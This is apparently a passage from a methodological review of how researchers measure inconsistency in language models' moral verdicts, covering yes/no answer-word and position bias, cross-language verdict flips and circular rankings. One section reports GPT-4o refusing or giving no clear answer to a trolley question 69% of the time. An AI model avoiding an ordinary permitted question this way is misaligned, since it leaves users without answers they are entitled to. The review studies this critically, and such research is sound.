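With the hypothetical model's approval rates of 60% and 40%, the stance is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, so the model favors neither side in the nurse's case. The pull toward "yes" is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

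Both probabilities have to refer to the same verdict. Subtracting the rate of "yes" answers under one wording from the rate under the other gives the model's stance, not its bias. A tester who did this here would subtract 60% from 60% and wrongly conclude that there was no bias.

To separate the word from its position, Huang asks each pair twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Call the two pulls d_yf and d_nf. Then:

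word pull = ½(d_yf + d_nf)

position pull = ½(d_yf − d_nf)

The word pull and the position pull add up to d_yf, the apparent bias that an ordinary "yes or no" test would measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91, the largest in the study, which means it answered "no" about 96% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and opposing the same acts. Its word pull was −0.70 and its position pull was −0.21. By the formulas, printing "no" first would still leave a bias of −0.49, toward "no".

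### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

The word pull still combines two things, since "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore repeats the questions with letters as the answers, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Half the prompts swap the letters' meanings, half swap the printed order, and half ask about opposing rather than approving. If the model still gives the affirmative answer more than half the time, Huang calls the excess "verdict attachment".

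| Component, without reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word pull | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position pull | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, A/B labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 is the worst model in the study by the ordinary test and Luna, a newer model, is among the best, but their order reverses with letters as the answer labels. Luna's attachment of +0.42 means that it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. Based on the stance Huang also reports, it gave that answer about 57% of the time when it meant approving of the act and 85% when it meant opposing it, so Luna must often have both approved of and opposed the same act. The attachment also appeared with four other sets of labels and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

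Huang describes this component as hidden beneath the near-zero apparent bias, but the two results are hard to reconcile. A bias toward affirmative verdicts should also make the model favor "yes" in yes/no questions. An opposite bias toward the word "no" may cancel it there, or the affirmative bias may arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a label. The yes/no results alone can't show which explanation is right.

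The attachment also depends on how the tester reverses the question. In a supplementary experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", so that the two questions were about opposite actions, such as leaving the meeting and staying in it. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. All three new intervals include zero. A word pull of −0.29 toward "no" also appeared where there had been almost none. The main figure of +0.42 therefore describes how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", not a general attachment to saying yes.

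Random drift is unlikely to explain the drop. When Huang re-sent 920 identical prompts to Luna days later, only 85.6% of the answers matched, but the average stance moved by just 0.001.

Sonnet 4.5's bias persisted after the same rewrite. Its apparent bias went from −0.91 to −0.96 and its word pull from −0.70 to −0.85, although its position pull halved. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because many of the model's answers didn't follow the required format. Only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no questions were complete, and the letter results cover eleven of the eighteen dilemmas.

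A neutral respondent might also answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" without contradiction. Huang has three replies. First, when the models answered in their own words, they committed to one option in 97.5% of responses. Second, the pull mostly disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", whereas a neutral respondent would have kept choosing the label for "no". Third, GPT-5.4-mini had almost no word pull, even though it was close to undecided on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5. The second reply is the most convincing because replacing the words tests neutrality directly.

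Response-form bias was common. All 23 configurations had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero. After correcting for the number of comparisons and leaving out effects of 0.05 or less, 20 still did.

Reasoning before answering affected some components more than others. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank by 0.70. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. A "low" reasoning setting may produce no reasoning at all, as on 99.1% of Sonnet 5's calls, so testers should record how much the model wrote before answering.

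### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A small average bias can mean that the form has little effect on the model, or that the test cases were too easy to show the effect. Huang separates these possibilities with a model of how a stance becomes a yes/no answer:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, measured separately with numerical ratings. Susceptibility, m, is how far the form of the question shifts that stance. Decisiveness, s, controls how sharply the answer changes as the stance crosses zero, and a smaller s means a more decisive model.

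The nurse numbers fit a stance of 0, an m of 0.2 and an s of 0.5, which give approval probabilities of about 60% and 40% under the two wordings. If the same model faced a clearer case with a stance of 0.8, the probabilities would be 88% and 77%, and the pull would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. A far more decisive model, with the same m but an s of 0.05, would approve in the nurse case 98% of the time under one wording and 2% under the other, but would nearly always approve in the clearer case under both. A tester who used only clear cases would call this second model perfectly consistent, even though the wording shifts its stance exactly as much as it shifts the first model's.

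This is probably why the choice of dilemmas made such a difference to Lee and colleagues' results. They kept only cases on which a model gave conflicting verdicts when playing five schools of moral philosophy. The average rate of double "no" on those cases was about 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of all their usable cases. A model is more likely to be nearly undecided on disputed cases, so even a modest bias can change its answer.

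In Huang's fits, word pulls that look equally small have different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an m of −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. It was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large susceptibility would have shown up. But its verdict attachment was +0.22, so it was steady only with respect to the answer word. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. In the fit, its small average comes from two opposing pulls, one toward "no" and one toward the first option.

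The fit describes averages better than it predicts single cases. Huang used it to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas before looking at them. The average word pull was predicted to be −0.44 and was −0.49, while the average position effect was predicted to be −0.37 and was −0.32. Across individual dilemmas, predictions and results correlated at only 0.20 for word pull and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than the fit.

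### Three ways to recover the judgment

Numerical ratings avoid the yes/no choice. Huang asked how morally acceptable each option was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, the wording, the meaning of the high and low ends, and which of the two options the model rated. Subtracting the average rating of one option from that of the other gives the stance θ. The typical spread across equivalent versions was between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. The weakness of this method is that the model doesn't have to decide what the nurse should do, since it can rate both options 5 out of 10.

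A tester who needs a yes or a no can use balanced forms and report z. Four prompts per dilemma are enough to cancel the effects of answer word and option order. But balancing fails when these effects are too strong. If a model answers "no" to everything, p₊ is 0, p₋ is 1 and the stance z is 0, whatever the model would have recommended in its own words. This nearly happened in the rewritten version of the experiment, where Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered "no" and their measured stances shrank toward zero. A tester should therefore report b alongside z, and distrust a z near 0 when b is near −1 or +1.

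In the third method, the model states its decision in its own words, and a second model records which option it chose. Huang collected 23,035 such answers from 21 of the configurations and had models from two companies record each one. The two agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether an answer contained a choice at all. The classifier in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study did far worse, but its task was harder, since Huang instructed the answering models to name one of two courses of action.

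The three methods ranked the dilemmas similarly. In the typical configuration, the free-text stance correlated at 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced forms. The methods could still give different verdicts, because the correlation would not change if free text made a model more favourable to breaking rules by the same amount in every dilemma.

Free text is the best default for testing a chatbot, because it is closest to what users see and one answer and one transcription take less work than 24 ratings. Balanced forms suit systems that must output a yes or a no in actual use, such as content filters, because response-form bias affects their decisions. Ratings are most useful for finding the dilemmas on which a model's judgment is nearly neutral, since the other two methods need the most repetitions there.

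### Findings that depended on one form

Takemoto's *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. A model had to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", each of which killed one group and spared another. The study found that most models' choices matched broad human priorities, such as sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

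Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran the experiment on Llama-2-7B and got nearly identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent priorities reversed.

A model that always picks (B) can appear to have moral priorities. Oh and Demberg traced these apparent priorities to the way the original program generated the dilemmas. In dilemmas about group size, the same kind of option came first about 75% of the time. In dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, the order was the same in all 24,831 cases. A preference for a label therefore looked like a preference for a group of people.

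They then generated a balanced set and tested more models. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B showed more consistent priorities, though these often differed from the ones in the original study. Even for Llama-3.1-70B, changing the labels to letters altered 19.8% of answers, and printing "Case 2" above "Case 1" altered 36.7%. For Llama-2-7B, changing the labels to letters altered 53.2% of answers, about what random choice would produce. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, but noise can't explain why a model chooses the same label nearly every time.

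In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. A utilitarian answer judges an act only by its total consequences. In their prompt, they named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or a no.

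Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several versions of the prompt. With the original wording, GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever only 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It answered "yes" 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario in full, and 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The original figure was low mostly because GPT-4o avoided giving advice. Reversing the order of "Yes or No" made no difference to GPT-4o's answers, so a test for order effects alone would have missed this problem.

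Himmelreich also argues that reasoning can't be the cause, because GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason first either and answered "yes" to the lever 100% of the time. This argument is weak because, by Himmelreich's own account, GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its answers may show only a bias toward the word "yes", the opposite of Sonnet 4.5's bias toward "no". The change in GPT-4o's answers is better evidence against the original claim.

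The claim partly holds in the bridge case. When the scenario was described in full, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing 71% and 43% of the time, and the other two models never did. When the question was instead whether pushing is morally permissible, the rates of endorsement were 53% for o3-mini, 9% for o3 and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. These differences needn't be contradictions, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. This version therefore changed the meaning of the question as well as its form.

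Changes over time can also distort such comparisons. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the same lever prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, but only 14% of the time on March 14, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version on both dates. Himmelreich suspects that safety filters outside the model changed. A tester comparing two forms of a question should therefore alternate them within one session, to avoid mistaking a change over time for an effect of the form.

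## Comparing verdicts across languages

Translating a case changes every word, including the answer words, so a comparison between languages can confuse the effects of rewording, response-form bias and the language itself with one another. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she agrees to a paternity test. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model that condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

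### Measuring the gap between languages

A tester first has each case translated, ideally by two independent translators, and asks bilingual readers to check every fact that bears on the verdict. Automatic similarity scores can't replace these readers, because a mistranslation that only drops a "not" can still score high. Good translations can also score low, as Li and colleagues found when "frenemies" was translated as the Chinese for "plastic sisters".

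Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *MET* that a literal translation into Korean or Hindi keeps a story's American setting, such as Thanksgiving or a Wendy's. For their benchmark, a model adapted the stories, so that Amazon might become a Korean company such as Naver, and native speakers reviewed them. An adapted story reads more naturally, but its facts have changed, so a different verdict isn't necessarily inconsistent. Literal translations are therefore better for measuring how often verdicts flip between languages, and adapted ones for finding out how well a model serves people in each language.

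The answer format should stay the same throughout, with numerals instead of translated words for "yes" and "no", and with the order of the options balanced. The tester also needs paraphrases within each language, to serve as a baseline:

language effect = D_AB − ½(D_AA + D_BB)

D_AB is how often a model gives different verdicts on a version in language A and a version in language B. D_AA and D_BB are how often it gives different verdicts on two paraphrases in the same language. Suppose a model approves of the nurse telling the sister in 70% of its answers to English paraphrases and 40% of its answers to Hindi ones. An English and a Hindi answer then disagree 54% of the time, compared with 42% for two English answers and 48% for two Hindi answers. The language effect is 9 points, which is the 54% rate minus the 45% average of the two same-language rates.

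An apparent language effect can disappear when the questions are reworded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political opinions. Changing the language moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 2.125 points with the official wording, but by −0.031 with paraphrased questions. The overall pattern of differences between languages remained after paraphrasing, though some individual shifts did not.

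### Three studies from 2024

The first large comparisons used the self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human decisions. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) put 460 such dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. They measured how often each model spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and so on, and how far these rates were from human rates. All the models' verdicts varied across languages. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave more weight to animals in languages such as Georgian and Filipino.

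For most models, distance from human choices did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against "language inequality", but the number of speakers is a poor proxy for the amount of training text. Hindi, for example, has several times as many speakers as German but far less text online.

They also ran a paraphrase test with two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language got the same answer 81% of the time, so about 19% of pairs got different answers without any change of language.

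*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) tested twelve models on 6,500 Moral Machine scenarios in ten languages. Five models gave too few usable answers to analyse, and three others chose more or less at random. Across all the models, 38% of sessions in Arabic were invalid, compared with 1% in English. Some models answered Korean and Chinese prompts with characters from those scripts instead of "1" or "2". None of the models reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries found in human choices.

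The two studies reached very different results for Llama 3 70B. Jin and colleagues rank it among the three models closest to human choices, while Vida and colleagues report that it preferred saving pets over people and fewer lives over more. The difference may come from how the question was posed. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save", whereas Vida and colleagues asked it to choose one of two scenarios, each describing who would die. A model that answered the second question by picking the group to save would appear to favor that group's death.

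*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested models in six languages with the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning. After judging each of nine dilemmas, a model ranked the four most important of twelve considerations, which earned 40, 30, 20 and 10 points in order. The "post-conventional" score is the total for considerations that appeal to principles such as justice and rights rather than to self-interest or social rules. ChatGPT scored 48.1 in English but 25.6 in Hindi, which is no better than ranking at random. GPT-4's scores varied less and were above 40 in every language.

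This score measures which reasons a model prefers, so a high score doesn't mean the verdict is right. The verdicts also varied by language, and GPT-4's and Llama 2's differed most between English and Russian. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that models may have absorbed the values of Russian speakers, since Russia is far from English-speaking countries on a map based on the World Values Survey. But China is close to Russia on that map, and all the models gave different verdicts in Chinese and Russian.

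### Thirteen newer models against three sets of human judgments

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model's verdicts in a language match the judgments of people who speak it. The latest version of the study covers 13 open-weight (downloadable) models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. The models judged cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

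The human judgments came from four benchmarks. MoralExceptQA and ETHICS contain English judgments, and CMoralEval contains Chinese ones. The researchers translated all three into the other languages. UniMoral needed no translation because speakers of each language supplied both the dilemmas and the judgments. The study used 194 UniMoral dilemmas per language.

On the English benchmarks, a model's verdict on the same case differed between English and Spanish 18% of the time, between English and Russian 20%, and between English and Chinese 21%. On the Chinese benchmark, Chinese and English verdicts differed 18% of the time. Farid and colleagues did not measure how often verdicts differ between paraphrases in one language. The 19% that Jin and colleagues found comes from other models and other questions, so it can't simply be subtracted from these rates, but it suggests that wording or noise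 could account for much of the differences.

Weighted F1 measures agreement with the human judgments, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the right answers are evenly split between two options, guessing at random scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores 0.33. The table shows averages over the 13 models.

| Language of the prompt | Judgments from speakers of that language (UniMoral) | Chinese judgments (CMoralEval) |
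|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.37 |

English also scored best on the English benchmarks, with averages from 0.72 to 0.93. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the judgments can fully explain English's lead. UniMoral is their best evidence for this, although its dilemmas differ between languages and may be harder in some.

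English's advantage on the Chinese judgments is much less secure. According to the paper's text, Russian has the highest average on CMoralEval, at 0.51, but the scores listed for each model give English a slightly higher average. Either way, the best averages are close to what guessing would score. Only six of the 13 models did better in English than in Chinese, and without three of the Gemma 4 models, Chinese would have a higher average than English.

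The lowest scores probably reflect something other than moral judgment. A model that always gave the same answer would get about 0.32 on two-way choices, which is the Hindi average. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.93 in Hindi on the ETHICS questions about justice and 0.13 on those about duties. Poor Hindi or a distinctive Hindi morality would not easily explain both scores. The researchers used a separate prompt for each of the 48 combinations of benchmark and language, so a confusing instruction or an unreadable answer under one prompt would look like an effect of language.

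### Whether the reasoning differs less than the verdicts

Farid and colleagues also compared the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B gave in each language. Another model scored each explanation for the influence of ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages (38% to 56%), and deontology, an ethics of duties and rules, had the largest in Hindi (38%). The steps of reasoning, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle, were broadly similar in all six languages. An expert who labelled 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with the scoring model. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is more similar across languages than the verdicts are.

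The similarity arises partly because many of the prompts specified a framework, for instance by telling the model to judge as a utilitarian. Averages can also match even when individual cases differ. For example, a model could give utilitarian reasons half the time in both Russian and Spanish, but for different dilemmas.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 across languages on about 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The reasoning differed more between languages than between English paraphrases, and measures of overall similarity overstated how well the individual steps agreed. However, the baseline used only English paraphrases, so noisier reasoning in the other languages may explain part of the gap.

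### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model may give a different verdict in Chinese because it understood the story differently or because it reasoned differently when writing in Chinese. Li and colleagues separated these two causes by testing all four combinations of English and Chinese for the story and the written reasoning. In one mixed condition, for example, a model read an English story and was told to think only in Chinese. The stories were 847 Reddit posts and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval. Nine reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, completed all four conditions.

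On the Reddit posts, flip rates ranged from 15.6% for Claude to 36.5% for Baidu's Ernie 4.5. Each model answered once per condition at temperature zero, and the reported flip rates have no baseline for how often paraphrasing alone changes a verdict.

On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language moved the share of narrators blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3. The blame rates listed for each model in the paper instead give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit posts, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese dilemmas. The reasoning language had the larger effect in both calculations, but it is uncertain whether that effect was roughly twice as large, as the paper's summary states.

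On the Reddit posts, changing the story language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, and on the Chinese dilemmas it flipped clearly more for four of the nine models. Average blame rates give a different result, probably because flips caused by the story language go in both directions and partly cancel out. Testers should therefore report flips as well as average blame rates.

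With a second translation, made by Google Translate instead of a language model, the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story language. But the overall drop in blame from the all-English condition to the all-Chinese condition shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The difference between the two translations was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to justify using more than one translator.

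Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations was similar across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers infer that language affected how harsh the verdicts were but not the models' priorities. A difference in harshness would be easier to correct than a difference in priorities. However, the estimates come from a simple formula that predicts verdicts only moderately well, so it could miss subtler changes.

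### Should the verdict be the same in every language?

One side argues that verdicts should match across languages because translation doesn't change the facts of a case. If the nurse, the patient and the sister are the same in English and Hindi, supervenience requires the same verdict. Users also have no way of knowing that someone asking in another language got a different verdict. Vida and colleagues add that a model with the same moral preferences in every language would be more predictable and more credible.

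The other side replies that the language of a question suggests which community the user belongs to, and that community's norms may bear on the case. Vida and colleagues also acknowledge that a uniform model would not represent the real differences between cultures. In a place where families routinely share medical news and patients know it, the patient may have less reason to expect the nurse to stay silent. Even someone who rejects moral relativism can accept this difference, because a patient's expectations affect what counts as a betrayal.

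But those expectations depend on where the nurse works, not on the language of the question, so a case about a nurse in Delhi should get the same verdict in English and in Hindi. When the prompt leaves out the setting, its language is only a clue to it, and often a poor one. Hindi narrows the possibilities considerably, but a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles. Lee, Kwon and colleagues use language as a proxy for culture but acknowledge that cultural boundaries are uncertain. Farid and colleagues explicitly decline to treat language as a direct proxy.

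Testers can avoid much of the dispute by naming the setting in every language version and requiring the same verdict. If the setting is missing, different verdicts across languages are defensible when the model cites a local norm that people there actually hold, but the model would do better to ask where the case takes place.

### Telling adaptation from weaker competence

Fine-tuning a model to give the same verdicts in every language could correct misunderstandings, but it could also erase a legitimate response to local norms. If verdicts differ because the model adapts to those norms, they should be closer to the verdicts of local people and stay steady when the tester repeats the question, and the differences between languages should disappear once the prompt names the setting. If they differ because the model is less competent in some languages, it should produce noise, misreadings and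 unusable answers in those languages, and these problems should shrink as models improve.

The comparisons with people are mostly evidence against adaptation. Models agreed least with native speakers' judgments in Arabic and Hindi. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, their choices on UniMoral were not significantly related to the moral values of the people who judged the same dilemmas, although 194 dilemmas per language may be too few to detect a modest relation. On Li and colleagues' Chinese dilemmas, switching everything from English to Chinese lowered the average rate at which models blamed the narrator from 33% to 29%, further from the 50% rate in the human labels.

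A model's explanation can also show that it misread the scenario. In one case from Farid and colleagues, someone stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break after overworking herself. In Arabic, the model called stopping unreasonable, but its explanation, that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her, was a reason to stop. In Russian, the same model reached the expected verdict but took the trainer's exhaustion as a sign of inefficiency.

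Another approach is to state the relevant values in the prompt. In the benchmark by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, the model reads a description of a character and judges whether an act is acceptable from that character's perspective, so the user's community shouldn't affect the answer. Three small models still scored 11 to 16 points lower on average in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish. The adapted stories weren't identical, but a gap that large suggests the models are less competent in the lower-scoring languages.

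Asking a model the same question repeatedly in each language can help show whether its verdicts differ consistently or only by chance. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes much of the performance gap between languages on factual questions to more variable answers in the weaker language, and reduces the gap by combining several answers. If moral verdicts in Hindi and English also converge when a tester combines repeated answers, the original difference was mostly noise, but if the majority verdict still differs between the two languages, noise can't explain the difference.

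Weak language competence therefore better explains most of the trouble in Hindi and Arabic. The evidence is less clear for languages that models handle well. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the differences shrank but did not disappear, so some of them may come from norms that the models associate with Chinese. The effect of model size also varies. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally did better than smaller ones in Arabic and Hindi, but larger Gemma 4 models did not.

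People also judge differently in a foreign language, giving more utilitarian answers to dilemmas than they do in their native one, according to research that Khandelwal and colleagues review. The usual explanation is a weaker emotional response, and greater proficiency and familiarity with the culture may reduce the effect. Since a bilingual person has the same background in both languages, the effect shows that language can influence judgment even when the community being judged is the same.

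Li and colleagues suggest that models may have learned similar associations from human text, in which case the differences might not be a failure of training. But a human parallel doesn't justify the differences, just as human framing effects don't justify a model's. The parallel is also inexact. If English is the closest thing these models have to a native language, the human pattern would predict more utilitarian reasoning in Hindi, but Hindi was the one language in which Farid and colleagues found that utilitarianism did not come first.

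## Checking verdicts against principles, rankings and rules

Tests of wording, answer form and language all compare verdicts on the same case, so they can't detect a conflict between verdicts on different cases. Suppose the sister asks the nurse directly whether she is at risk. The nurse can tell her, lie to her or refuse to answer. A hypothetical model judges that telling is worse than lying, lying is worse than refusing, and refusing is worse than telling. It gives these verdicts in every wording, language and option order. Its flip rate is zero, but whichever option the nurse chooses, the model judges another option better.

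To find such conflicts, a tester needs something that links one verdict to another, such as a moral theory, a ranking or a set of rules. The link is an assumption about how the verdicts should fit together. If it is wrong, the tester will find contradictions that aren't there.

### Contradictions under one moral theory

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions among answers that were meant to follow the same moral theory. Their four scenarios involve telling a comforting lie to a mother with dementia, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes, and dismissing a remorseful employee. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts to invite deontological reasoning, three for utilitarian reasoning, and three for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B answered all 36 prompts.

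Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permissible or forbidden. O(a) means act a is obligatory, and P(b) means act b is permissible. If nobody can do both a and b, then O(a) in one answer contradicts P(b) in another. The researchers compared the three answers in pairs for each scenario and theory.

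In one of their examples, a library manager must either expand the busy branches or spread the money across smaller ones. In one prompt, the utilitarian argument was that funding small rural branches would do more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. Llama called funding the smaller branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which the translation turned into an obligation. The argument in another prompt was that an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. Llama replied that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. The researchers count the pair as a contradiction, because an obligation to fund the smaller branches would forbid favouring the busy ones.

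Whether the answers contradict each other depends on the translation of "morally justifiable". The phrase usually means permissible, and both policies can be permissible. Llama's second answer also went on to recommend serving every branch, so the two answers lean toward the same policy. Even opposite verdicts could have been consistent, because the prompts stated different consequences and a utilitarian should change the verdict when the consequences change.

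The 78% contradiction rate represents seven of nine pairs of answers, all to the deontological prompts about the dementia lie. Across all the paper's tables, the total is 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18%. At least one of the seven is doubtful. The tables count every pair of Llama's answers to those prompts as conflicting, including one that the paper discusses in detail. One answer in that pair bases the morality of the lie on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that the two statements "do not completely align", but both could be true. Reclassifying this pair would lower the rate to 67%.

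With so few prompts, the translation matters a great deal, and the main text gives no rate of agreement between independent translations. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the design can't show how much the answers vary by chance. The rates are also weak evidence about the much larger models behind the major chatbots.

The prompts also never named the ethical theory they were meant to elicit, because the researchers didn't want to bias the answers. GPT-OSS-20B therefore discussed Kantian, consequentialist and care ethics in a single answer about the dementia lie, and an answer that draws on several theories doesn't have to agree with any one of them. A stronger test would name the theory, repeat each prompt, and have the model end with "obligatory", "permissible" or "forbidden", so that nobody has to translate its answer into a verdict.

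The tester must still assume that the theory settles the case. Deontologists disagree about whether a duty to protect someone can outweigh the duty not to lie, and in a genuine dilemma two duties may conflict even if the reasoning is sound. An exception is legitimate if the model states a condition and applies it consistently. If it permits the lie because the mother can't retain the truth, it should permit a similar lie to a father in the same state, and it should at least be less willing to permit one when the patient can remember.

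### Rankings that go in a circle

Checking a model's rankings requires less agreement about ethics than checking its verdicts against a theory, because the check doesn't depend on which act the model considers worst. It tests whether the rankings are transitive. If the model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. They drew on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, and used seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one group of seven acts, a man whips his pony for breaking loose (physical care), and a coach celebrates with the players who have just beaten his team (loyalty). For each of the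 21 possible pairs of acts, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse.

There were six such groups, from more to less severe, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. That made 12 sets of choices for each of five models, or 60 in all. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers. Repeating a prompt gives the same probabilities, so there is no sampling noise to subtract.

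They compared each set with three standards:

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak single ranking | One ranking agrees with the model's choice at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive single ranking | One ranking agrees with it at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | Drawing at random from several rankings could produce all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

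The mixture standard covers a model that has several coherent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. Suppose it draws equally often from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, with the worst act first. It will then judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each two-thirds of the time. The majority verdicts form a cycle, although each ranking is coherent.

A mixture can't explain every pattern, however. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so:

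P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

A model that always puts A over B and B over C, but puts A over C only half the time, breaks this limit but still meets the weak standard. Further conditions apply with seven acts, so the researchers checked each set against all 5,040 possible rankings.

GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the weak standard and six meeting the decisive one. DeepSeek V3.2 met the weak standard nine times and never met the decisive one. These results are far from random, since picking the winner of each pair by coin toss would produce a ranking only about 0.24% of the time.

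But a model can meet all three standards with a ranking that has nothing to do with morality. If the acts always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would produce a ranking that copied the sequence, so the reversed presentations are essential. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. In GPT-5.2's most severe group, only two neighbouring acts swapped places, but in Gemini 2.5 Flash's fifth group, the ranking almost reversed. Whipping the pony was the worst act and the coach's celebration the least bad in one order, and they traded places in the other. A tester should therefore report how far the rankings moved as well as how many changed.

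When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, the disorder mostly disappeared. Four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like the ranking of most people in an earlier study. Gemini's average met the mixture standard, although none of its 12 sets did. The researchers conclude that averaging creates an orderly hierarchy that the individual choices don't have. They overstate this slightly for GPT-5.2. They write in the abstract that the averaged structure matches no individual set, but their detailed results list the same ranking as the average for GPT-5.2's fourth group, in both orders.

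Their average also combines two operations. Averaging the two orders of one pair cancels a pull toward the first option, just as balanced forms cancel a pull toward "yes" or "no", but averaging over different acts can hide real conflicts. The paper doesn't report a test that averages only over order, which would show how much of the disorder is position bias.

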